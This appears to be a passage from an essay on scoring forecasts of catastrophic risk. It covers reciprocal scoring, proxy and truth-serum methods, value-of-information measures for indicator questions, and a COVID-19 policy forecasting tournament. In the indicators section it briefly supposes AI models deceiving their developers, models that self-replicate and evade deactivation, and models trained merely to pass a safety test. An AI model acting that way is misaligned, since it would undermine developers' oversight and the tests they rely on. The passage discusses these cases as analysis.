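But the prize alone does not make people truthful. If *a* is zero, so that forecasters care only about the money, everyone reporting double their signal is an equilibrium, because each expects the average to be twice the truth and does best by doubling too. If *a* is above zero, someone who expects the others to double would report a little less than double, and honesty is the only equilibrium of this kind. So the prize makes people agree, and their own concern for the truth, like Anna in the three-player game, determines what they agree on.

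### Shared starting points and shared mistakes

Forecasters of catastrophe do not have flat priors, because they have read many of the same books and know the same famous estimates. Suppose everyone starts from a published figure of 100 million pandemic deaths and considers it as reliable as one person's own research. If a forecaster's research suggests 500 million, her honest estimate is halfway between, at 300 million.

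Reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to report less. She expects the other forecasters' research to point to about 300 million on average, but she also expects each of them to pull their answer towards the published figure. If an honest forecaster would put a weight of *w* on her own research, the weight she puts on it in equilibrium is

*aw* / (*a* + *p*(1 − *w*)).

This weight is less than *w* whenever there is a prize and the prior is informative. If *w* is one half and the prize matters to her four times as much as the truth, the weight is one sixth, and she reports about 167 million. As the prize grows relative to her concern for the truth, the weight falls towards zero, and in the limit everyone repeats the published figure.

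This matters for policies because a policy's estimated effect is the difference between two forecasts, and the same pull acts on both. A specialist with good evidence that a popular treaty would fail has a reason to report an effect close to the conventional estimate. If both teams do this, their estimates will be less noisy and agree more closely, but partly because of what everyone believed before the study began.

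Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may suppress private information, and propose large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read a useful article in an uncommon language, and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use it in her forecast. The argument is weaker for rarer knowledge, because if each person has only a 1% chance, the other team misses the article 61% of the time. The person who finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Lehmann raises the same doubt about experts, who may expect the other group's median to leave out what only they know.

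Shared mistakes are harder to deal with, because nobody loses money by making them. If every forecaster relies on the same flawed model of how a pathogen spreads, both teams give the same wrong answer and collect their prizes. A forecaster who notices the flaw, and thinks nobody else has, does best by correcting only *a*/(*a* + *p*) of the error, where *a* is the weight she gives to accuracy and *p* is the weight she gives to the prize. If the prize matters four times as much to her as accuracy, she corrects a fifth of the error. If the question were going to resolve and her forecast were graded by Brier score, she would correct all of it and score better than the crowd.

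Karger and colleagues' main defence against shared bias is that superforecasters have good records in past tournaments. If the other team is well calibrated, forecasters have no reason to shade their answers towards its supposed prejudices. These records help, but a team can be excellent at predicting next year's elections and still share a mistaken view of extinction. A good record also does not stop people from shading their answers. After the group's COVID-19 policy tournament, more than a third of the forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

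Cheating is easier to prevent. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers and skip the research, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, using more than two of them, or comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of other teams. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges award prizes for the best written reasoning.

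### Other ways to pay without an outcome

Several older methods use what one person says as evidence about what another will say. Miller and colleagues proposed one of them, peer prediction, in 2005. In Lehmann's example, a journal editor wants to know whether a paper is good. A referee who likes the paper should think it more likely that another referee will like it too. The editor converts the first referee's verdict into a probability that the second approves, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the second referee's verdict. To do this, the editor must know what referees believe about papers in general and how far one reading should change their minds. When Gao and colleagues had people play a simple version many times, the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more truthful.

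Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) can be used without knowing what respondents believed beforehand. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns more if her prediction is accurate, and also if her own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents say that a treaty would reduce the risk of war, but the group predicted 20% on average, those who said so receive a bonus. This favours honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each should expect the group to underestimate how many share her view.

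The truth serum still assumes that respondents had the same beliefs before they received their private information, but Lehmann points to data in which those beliefs were often very different. Groups can still profit from coordinated lies. The original version also needs a large group, and it requires answers from a fixed list, so a survey on extinction would have to sort probabilities into bands.

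Most experiments on the truth serum tell participants that honesty will maximise their earnings without explaining the scoring, an approach that Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It is effective. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when the question was hypothetical. Among people told that honesty would earn them more, the figure was 47%. But this result shows the effect of the instruction, and the researchers might have obtained it without any scoring. The instruction is also true only if the other respondents are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

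Proxy scoring is closer to reciprocal scoring. The organiser calculates a stand-in for the outcome from the forecasts and scores each person against it. Under a squared-error rule, a forecaster does best by reporting what she expects the stand-in to be. This matches her true belief if she considers the stand-in an unbiased estimate. In a variant from a talk by Himmelstein (2021), the organiser averages the Brier scores a forecaster would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. For any one question, this average differs from the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's probability by the same amount for everyone, so the two methods rank forecasters identically.

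Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested proxy scoring on data from a geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with proper scoring when there were few questions. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), they recommend using the average forecast, pushed further from 50%, as the stand-in for the outcome. That adjustment is risky for catastrophes because squaring the odds, one simple way to make it, turns a forecast of 1% into about 0.01%. However, Lehmann reports that for low-probability events, Atanasov and colleagues found proxy scoring more accurate than offering no incentive, and about as good as the Brier score.

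A biased stand-in can also work if the organiser knows how often it is wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to adjust the score so that the errors cancel out on average. If the stand-in gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either direction, the corrected score is

[(1 − *e*) × (score if the stand-in is right) − *e* × (score if it is wrong)] / (1 − 2*e*).

If a forecast is 1% and the stand-in is wrong 10% of the time, the corrected Brier score is 1.1026 when the stand-in indicates a catastrophe and −0.1224 when it does not. When there is no catastrophe, the expected score is 0.0001, the same as the ordinary Brier score. The correction is accurate on average, but the two possible scores here differ by more than 1.2, so an organiser would need a huge number of questions to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. She would also need to know the stand-in's error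 rate. *Replication Markets* (2020), on a project that elicited confidence in scientific claims, describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge. For extinction this may be impossible, because there are no past cases in which to count the stand-in's mistakes.

### Markets that settle themselves

Forecasters could also see and learn from each other's answers. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people arrive one at a time, look at the forecasts so far and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and the organiser uses the logarithmic score to grade the earlier forecasts against it. Each person is paid according to how much her forecast improved on the previous one's score,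 except the final few, who receive a flat fee.

Suppose the market forecast is 5% and a new forecaster moves it to 10%. If the last forecast is 12%, she earns 0.12 × ln(10/5) + 0.88 × ln(90/95), or about 0.036. If the last forecast is 5%, she loses about 0.017. She should move the forecast only if she expects later forecasters to agree with her once they have added what they know.

Without the flat fee, people near the end could profit by exaggerating to push the final forecaster towards an extreme answer, because this rule pays more for confident agreement than for uncertain agreement. Hiding the earlier forecasts would prevent this but would encourage people to hedge towards the shared prior, as in reciprocal scoring. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the influence of any one report shrinks geometrically as later people add independent information. With enough people between the scored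 forecasters and the final one, paying against the final forecast works nearly as well as paying against the truth, and honesty is an equilibrium. If everyone copies the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and the scored forecasters earn nothing, so this lazy equilibrium is less attractive than under reciprocal scoring.

The proof assumes that everyone is rational, indifferent to risk and starts from the same prior, and that each possible piece of private information would lead to a different forecast. It also requires everyone's information to be independent given the truth, and neither too weak nor too strong. Ordinary prediction markets need most of the same assumptions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit these assumptions poorly. The sceptics and worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started with forecasts 250-fold apart, and many people who forecast AI risk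 rely on the same few arguments. Adding people to the market does not cancel errors that share a source.

For policy questions, this design lets the market's organisers ask directly about an intervention's effect, without randomising the decision or waiting for a government to act. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not run such a market, and they call empirical tests the most important next step. They also warn that small probabilities may be hard to elicit when the possible harm has no natural upper limit.

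Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that researchers, companies and governments should not adopt them yet, because the evidence is sparse and weak. He thinks the main reason is complexity. People who don't understand how their answers affect their pay have no reason to respond to the incentive. Reciprocal scoring is simpler than most of these methods, since an organiser can explain it in a sentence.

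### Scoring questions, explanations and policies

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose using reciprocal scoring for much more than probabilities. They call measures of agreement a silver standard, to be used cautiously when forecasts can't be compared with events, which is the gold standard. In the simplest application, forecasters answer each question about the distant future and also predict the other team's median answer. They then get feedback on their estimates for 2040 within days, which Karger and colleagues expect to make them more careful. The paper also proposes checking how well such forecasts predict what forecasters will say about the same event a year or two later. This would show whether the method picks up new evidence early, but not whether the later forecasts are right.

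They would also have teams design sets of indicator questions, with a separate team trying to predict each set. Knowing this gives the designers a reason to check whether they have missed an important warning sign or included a pointless one. But the weakness with private information applies here too. An original question is harder to predict than an obvious one, so a team that wants to be predictable may leave it out.

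The proposal for scoring explanations is sounder because it checks them against events. Each team writes explanations meant to improve the other team's forecasts, and an explanation's score is the average reduction in its readers' Brier scores. If an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.25, a gain of 0.24 for the explanation. If the event does not happen, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.25, a loss of 0.16. Teams therefore lose points for persuasive but misleading explanations. This can work only for questions that resolve. It can show that a school of thought explains the near future well, but we would still have to take that school's view of extinction on trust.

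To evaluate policies, Karger and colleagues would have two teams estimate the risk with and without each one and predict each other's estimates. They would count agreement on a ranking of the policies as success. They admit that teams could agree because they share misconceptions, and that this problem is more serious for policies than for explanations, since no event can ever correct an estimate of what an unadopted policy would have done. They would make teams use the best questions and explanations from the earlier stages and estimate each policy's effect separately for each combination of indicator events. This would help locate disagreements, but two teams that share a false assumption could still complete every stage without discovering it.

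Karger and colleagues illustrate the possible gains with an example in which the risk of extinction from biological causes is 10% and an expert's chosen policy would reduce it to 8%. They suppose that the four applications would multiply this reduction of two percentage points by 1.2, 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3, bringing it to about 4.3 points and leaving a risk of 5.7%. They describe the numbers as guesswork. The calculation also assumes that better forecasts and explanations lead directly to better policy choices, and a badly run stage would reduce the total gain.

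Karger and colleagues would not openly run a contest to predict which pathogens an attacker could most easily modify, because it would help attackers. They would also slow down where leading scientists are alarmed, as scientists were about engineered pandemics.

A more basic objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead for these forecasts to be worthwhile, and that the money would be better spent on making institutions resilient to shocks of every kind. Karger and colleagues reply that resilience is expensive too, so someone has to decide which threats to prepare for, and that decision rests on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. They concede that accuracy probably falls quickly as the horizon lengthens. To find the most useful horizon, they multiply an assumed curve for accuracy by an assumed curve for the benefit of early warning. If accuracy falls fast, forecasts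 are most useful five to ten years ahead. If reciprocal scoring slows the decline, the best range is 20 to 40 years. They expect people who care about the distant future to do best by concentrating on forecasts of the next five to ten years, provided they can find questions whose answers bear on the longer-term risk.

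## How to measure what a nearer-term question would reveal

A question about extinction by 2100 will resolve too late to be useful, but an indicator question about 2030 will resolve in time to provide some evidence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from climate policy. The ultimate question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100, and a possible indicator question is how high the average global temperature will be in 2040. Knowing that temperature would help people forecast the ultimate outcome, but would not settle it.

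Question writers can invent any number of indicators, but most would reveal almost nothing. *Conditional Trees* and *Roots of Disagreement*, both from the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore rank indicators by how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

### Conditional trees

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which points stand for uncertain events and arrows show which probabilities depend on which events. A full network needs a probability for each event under every combination of the events that point to it, so four yes-or-no indicators pointing to extinction would require 16 conditional forecasts of extinction. A conditional tree is a simplified network in which each link has one number, the factor by which an event makes the next one more or less likely. In an invented example from McCaslin's group, a person known to be vaccinated is half as likely to be infected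 as someone whose status is unknown, and learning that the person has also been exposed makes infection 3.5 times as likely. A forecaster who started at 10% would move to 5% and then to 17.5%. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

The baseline is an average of the two conditional forecasts, so an event with probability *q* can multiply the risk by at most 1/*q*.

A tree also doesn't show whether indicators overlap. If two safety tests always give the same result, each looks informative by itself, but the second adds nothing once you have seen the first. To look for overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of certain combinations of answers to four questions, and for the probability of extinction given each combination.

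The links do not have to be causal. A tree about infection could include exposure, which causes infection, or a positive test, which does not. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their interviewees to causal links or ask whether a given link was causal.

### Value of information

Suppose a forecaster's baseline is *p*, and after learning the answer to an indicator question she believes *p*′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

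KL(*p*′, *p*) = *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the improvement in her logarithmic score that she now expects from reporting *p*′ instead of *p*. It is zero if the answer changes nothing. Before the indicator resolves she does not know which change she will make, so the value of information averages the two, weighted by her own probability for each answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)).

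The most informative question possible is the ultimate question itself, whose answer would move her to 0% or 100%. Its value of information is the entropy of her baseline, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

Dividing an indicator's value by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. The ultimate question itself scores 100%, so a question writer could get a high score by including it in the indicator's criteria. Molly therefore bans indicators whose criteria overlap with the ultimate question.

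Expressing the divergence as a percentage of its maximum can reverse how two changes in a forecast rank. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The raw divergence ranks them the other way, at 0.00017 for the first change and 0.0015 for the second. Dividing each by its maximum gives 4.9% and 0.8%, the order the researchers wanted.

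The percentage also removes a difference in units. The Forecasting Research Institute's published values use logarithms to base 10, while *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models invent indicator questions, uses base 2, which makes every value 3.3 times as large. The formula is otherwise the same. *CruxBench* defines the value of information as the entropy of the baseline minus the average entropy left after the answer. This is mutual information, the amount two uncertain quantities reveal about each other. It is zero only if the answer to one has no bearing on the other. It is also symmetric, so the indicator reveals as much about the catastrophe as the catastrophe would reveal about the indicator, and the measure doesn't show which influences the other.

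### The two worked cases

We can apply these formulas to the two illustrative forecasters of Rosenberg and colleagues, who each see a 20% chance of some event. The worried forecaster's probability of catastrophe would move from 25% to 6.2% if the event happened and to 29.7% if it did not. The sceptic's would move from 1% to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it did not. In base 10, the calculation is as follows.

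| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence if the event happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| Divergence if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| Value of information (20% and 80% weights) | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum (entropy of the baseline) | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

These cases illustrate the median participant's single most informative question, which scored 5.29% in the worried group and 9.53% among the sceptics. The small gap in the worried case comes from rounding, as the 6.2% appears as 6.1% elsewhere in the report, which brings the share to about 5.3%.

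Calculating the expected fall in entropy gives the same totals. The worried forecaster's entropy falls by 0.1433 if the event happens and rises by 0.0200 if it does not, because 29.7% is closer to an even chance than 25%. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of those outcomes, the changes average to a fall of 0.0127, as in the table. The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only when averaged over both answers. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* treats them as equal for a positive answer alone, but here they are 0.0536 and 0.1433.

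A share of 5% is hard to interpret without the numbers behind it. The worried forecaster would cut her estimate by three quarters if the event happened, but she expects 95% of her uncertainty to remain. The sceptic's indicator has a higher percentage than hers but less than a fifth of the raw value, because he had little uncertainty to begin with.

### Value of discrimination

An answer may teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much they should expect it to narrow the gap between them. If Alice puts the risk at *a* and Bob puts it at *b*, their disagreement is

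D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*),

the sum of what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's view if he is right and what Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is. The value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once the indicator resolves:

VOD = D now − [*w* × D if C happens + (1 − *w*) × D if it does not].

Alice and Bob may also disagree about how likely C is, so *w* is a compromise between their probabilities. Its odds are the geometric mean of theirs, which is the square root of the product of their odds. A positive result means they should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart. Dividing the result by their present disagreement gives a percentage, as with the value of information.

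In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60% either way. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it does not, so his overall risk is 1%. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.53 if it did not. The compromise between their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, is even odds. Weighting the two outcomes equally gives a value of discrimination of about 0.52, or 40% of their current disagreement.

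That figure assumes even odds, which neither Alice nor Bob believes. Alice expects their disagreement to vanish almost completely. Bob is nearly certain that AGI will not arrive, in which case he would become slightly less worried and Alice would not, so he expects the disagreement to grow. An outsider can use the compromise to choose which questions to watch, but it predicts an agreement that Bob does not expect.

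If two coherent forecasters give an event the same probability, its value of discrimination can never be positive. Each baseline is then an average of conditional forecasts with the same weights, so the gap between the baselines can't be larger than the average gap between the conditional forecasts. A question can therefore be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the forecasters also disagree about its answer. The strongest convergent question in *Roots of Disagreement* fits this. It was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models can replicate and evade deactivation, and the median sceptic gave it a 1% chance while the median worried participant gave it 25%.

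### Rare events that would settle the matter

The value of information weights each answer by its probability, so a dramatic event can score poorly if it is unlikely. For each of the three events below, the forecaster starts from a baseline of 10%.

| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of maximum value of information | Average change in the forecast | Likelihood ratio |
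|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.16 points | 81 |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% | 1.6 points | 81 |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% | 2 points | 1.2 |

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the event is in worlds that end in catastrophe with how probable it is in worlds that do not. The two rare events are equally good by that measure, and far better than the coin-flip event. The coin-flip event is best by the average change in the forecast, and it ranks between the two rare events by the value of information, ahead of the rarer one. Dai and colleagues point out that such measures can rank the same questions differently, and the choice between them depends on what the ranking is for.

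Probability matters when choosing questions for a panel, because an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance will almost always fail to occur and teach the panel almost nothing. Such an event still belongs on a list of warning signs, since watching for it may take little effort and its occurrence would greatly change the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues list these events separately as red flags. The median sceptic would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% after two escalating disasters caused by AI, but gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so the question ranked low. McCaslin's interviewers asked experts for events with at least a 10% chance and found that they still tended to propose dramatic, improbable ones.

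### Changing a belief without changing a decision

In health economics and statistics, "value of information" usually means something else. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes it as a framework from decision theory for estimating what it is worth to learn more. In that sense, information has no value if no answer would change what the decision-maker does.

In the two worked cases, the worried forecaster's indicator is more than five times as informative as the sceptic's by the raw formula, but it can be less useful for making a decision. Suppose a programme would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a government thinks it worth the cost if it removes more than one percentage point of risk. An official who shares the worried forecaster's beliefs would fund it now, since it removes 12.5 points. She would also fund it if the event happened (3.1 points) or did not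 (14.9 points), so learning the answer is worth nothing to her. A sceptical official would reject the programme now, since it removes half a point, but would fund it if the alarming event happened, since it would then remove about 1.7 points. Learning the answer is worth about 0.14 points of risk to him on average.

The formula also does not depend on when a question resolves. For the worried group in *Roots of Disagreement*, the highest-scoring question was whether world output would grow by 15% in a single year by 2070. The researchers left it out of their rankings of the best indicators because it resolves forty years after the others. The answer would come too late to be more than a little help to a government deciding this decade.

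### Trusting the forecaster's own answers

Every number in the calculation comes from the forecaster. If she wrongly believes that a war between major powers would double the risk from AI, war will score well as an indicator, and the score won't reveal the mistake. The value of information describes what she expects to learn. Only later events can show whether she changes her mind as she predicted and whether she was right to do so.

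Careless forecasts can also produce a positive value, because the code that Molly published accepts inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, thinks harder, and then says 13% whether or not the event happens. Her answers imply that the event is irrelevant, but the formula still gives it 1.4% of the maximum. That is more than the median of 1.15% for the sceptics' best question in *Roots of Disagreement*. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the forecast for the case where the event doesn't happen, instead of asking for it.

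Some evidence from AI models suggests that a forecaster may not know what its own forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had language models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, running each forecast many times. They compared pairs of runs to find the factual questions on which the runs disagreed, and also asked models to name those questions in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been randomly shuffled between them. For the Metaculus events, the model naming questions in advance lacked the web searches that the forecasts used. The paper's definition of a crux is also narrower than the one behind the value of information, since a fact on which every run agrees does not count, even if learning that it was false would change every forecast. People may be better at this,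 but the result is a reason to check stated conditionals where possible.

*CruxBench* estimates the value of indicators without asking anyone for a conditional forecast. AI models proposed indicators for 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, and Dai and colleagues compared the average price in the 24 hours before each indicator resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. Only one answer to each indicator occurs, so this comparison cannot give the value of a single indicator, but the average divergence over many indicators is an unbiased estimate of their average value. According to Reber and colleagues, the best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for moments picked at random, so nearly half of its score was ordinary price movement. Researchers could do the same for extinction by asking a panel for its estimate before and after each indicator resolves. That would test whether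 the indicators change the panel's opinion, but not whether they make it more accurate.

### Indicators and levers

A lever is something a person can change to change the outcome, while an indicator only has to be correlated with the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), a guide to breaking up large questions, similarly distinguishes drivers, which influence the issue directly, from signals, which show how a driver is trending.

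In the two-world example, suppose that advanced AI is hard to control in the alarming world (30% likely, with a 20% risk of catastrophe) but not in the calm one (2% risk). Without any policy, the forecaster puts the overall risk at 7.4%. A safety test has an 80% chance of catching an AI model deceiving its developers if AI is hard to control, and a 10% chance if it is not. If the test catches one, her forecast rises to 15.9%, and if it does not, her forecast falls to 3.6%. On average, the test removes 8.2% of her uncertainty, more than the median worried participant expected from their best question.

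Suppose a regulator notices that the risk is lower when no model fails, and orders developers to train their models until they all pass. If the training teaches models to pass this test and changes nothing else, the probability that AI is hard to control is still 30%, and the risk is still 7.4% rather than the 3.6% the regulator expected. The order also makes the test useless as an indicator, since models will now pass whether or not AI is hard to control.

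A shutdown system with the same effect as the policy in the two-world example would cut the risk from 7.4% to 5.6%. If a coin toss decides whether developers install it, learning whether they do has a value of information equal to 0.3% of the maximum. The test scores almost 30 times as high, although it could not save anyone.

For small changes, the value of information grows with the square of the difference between the two conditional forecasts, so a policy that removes half as much risk scores about a quarter as much. A useful but modest policy scores close to zero. The score also has no sign, so a policy that raised the risk by a similar amount would score about the same.

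Rosenberg and colleagues thought most of their participants had considered everything an event would reveal instead of isolating its effect, so they made few claims about whether the events themselves would be good or bad. Their highest-ranked questions resolving by 2030 show why that caution was needed. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to 5% or more. The worried participants would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. If new evidence changed those researchers' minds, that would be excellent news, but persuading them to announce lower numbers would not make anyone safer.

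## Experiments in forecasting the effects of policies

Some researchers have asked forecasters directly how much difference an intervention would make, and have looked for settings where they could check the answers. Their questions have ranged from the price of oil a few weeks ahead to the fate of rival civilisations in a computer game.

### A randomised test of reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring may make forecasts somewhat less accurate, since it does not reward forecasters for matching what happens. To measure this effect, Karger and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants, to forecast ten numbers for 30 June 2021. The forecasts were made on 4 and 5 June and covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the price of oil, the S&P 500 share index, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question,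 participants gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to what happened each won $100. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, winners were chosen by lottery.

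The main measure was the squared distance between a participant's middle estimate and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Karger and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its average.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
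|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Measured by medians, both rewarded groups were clearly more accurate than the control group, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.40, meaning that if the methods were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 40% of the time). This does not show that the two methods are equally accurate. Reciprocal scoring compares less well when measured by averages. The average error was 0.18 below the control group's with Brier scoring and 0.12 below it with reciprocal scoring. The gap between the two methods has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than Brier scoring or could lose most of its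 benefit.

The Brier group did better when Karger and colleagues counted all five estimates (p = 0.03), but this measure, the sum of the squared distances between each estimate and the outcome, rewards false confidence. In the paper's example, someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a temperature that turns out to be 75 gets a total of 1,125. Putting all five estimates very close to 80 would have cut the total to about 125, however unsure they were. The Brier group's median estimates spanned a narrower range than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and an equal range on the other two, so its advantage may come from narrower ranges rather than better judgement.

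Reciprocal scoring also had an advantage in this experiment that it would not have in forecasting extinction. Karger and colleagues promised the 17 superforecasters prizes for accuracy against the actual outcomes. If the reciprocal group was trying to match this panel, as seems likely, then its target still came from forecasters rewarded for predicting real events. For a question about 2100, the organiser would have to pay the panel for matching another group too, so no one's payment would depend on what happened.

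### From next month's temperature to rare disasters

All ten questions resolved within four weeks, and participants had a link to past data for each. They did not have to estimate the probability of a rare event or the effect of a policy.

Superforecasters' records have a similar gap. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report that question writers in the tournaments that made superforecasters' reputation deliberately chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The paper replies to the statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had criticised the use of sports-like tournaments to judge extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues defend the tournaments as a way to improve near-term forecasts that could serve as early warnings. They also concede that nobody has tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for extreme risks, and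 see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

Rarer events bring more false alarms for each correct one, even if forecasters' skill does not decline. In their illustration, a superforecaster who raises alarms for half of the events that happen also raises them for 16% of the events that do not, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. If half of the possible events happen, about three-quarters of the superforecaster's alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 happens, she raises about 320 false alarms for every correct one. The ordinary forecaster raises about 620, nearly twice as many, but a government could not afford an expensive response to every alarm from either of them.

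To be informative about extinction forecasts, the experiment would need many questions about rare events that resolve. Five hundred independent questions would be enough to tell whether a group that forecasts 1% or a group that forecasts 0.1% is right. About five of the events should happen if 1% is right, and probably none if 0.1% is right. An organiser could then compare a group scored on outcomes with a group scored on matching a panel that was itself paid only for agreement. This would show whether reciprocal scoring makes people careful about small probabilities, but it wouldn't test forecasts with distant deadlines.

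### The COVID-19 policy tournament

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on policy questions that nobody could resolve. They recruited two teams of forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments, with a final sample of 22. Each forecaster estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then how many would die if a policy took effect immediately across the country with all else equal. The study covered 11 single policies and two bundles. The short-term bundle combined a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order, and free masks for everyone. The long-term bundle combined school closures, a $20 billion prize for a vaccine, and a federal contact-tracing programme.

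The tournament lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see and discuss their teammates' forecasts.

Forecasters expected the short-term bundle to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020 compared with the baseline. The exact figures depend on whether one uses the median savings that Karger and colleagues publish for each policy or subtracts the median forecast of total deaths under that policy from the median baseline of 285,000, which is in the same appendix.

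| Policy | Published median saving | Baseline median minus policy median |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
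| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The two columns can differ without either being wrong, because the median of a set of differences does not have to equal the difference between two medians. But the ban on gatherings of more than ten people ranks third of the 13 options by the published savings and sixth by subtraction, and the vaccine prize either does nothing or saves 15,000 lives, depending on the column. A government could safely have used these results to favour the short-term bundle, but not to rank the options in the middle of the list.

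Some of the results show careful reasoning. The separate published estimates for the three policies in the short-term bundle add up to 64,750 lives saved, but forecasters estimated that the bundle would save only 48,000. They evidently thought that masks matter less when people stay at home. The estimates also describe what each policy would add to the situation in August 2020, so a federal ban on large gatherings got a low estimate partly because local bans and people's own caution had already made such gatherings rare.

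### How far off the baseline was

The forecasters' median baseline for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths in the main text, but the United States reported just under 379,000. The error was about twice the number of deaths they expected the best bundle to prevent. The reported total was within their range, since they put a 25% chance on more than 333,000 deaths and a 5% chance on more than 450,000. The forecast for 2021 was worse. Its median was about 110,000 deaths, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September.

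An error in the baseline forecast does not by itself make the forecasts of policy effects wrong. By early August 2020 about 160,000 Americans had already died, so the forecasters were predicting roughly 125,000 more deaths that year, and they expected the short-term bundle to prevent 38% of them. About 219,000 more people died that year. If the bundle had prevented the same share of those deaths, it would have saved about 84,000 lives, far more than the forecasters expected. Policies that each prevent a fixed share of deaths would have kept the same ranking.

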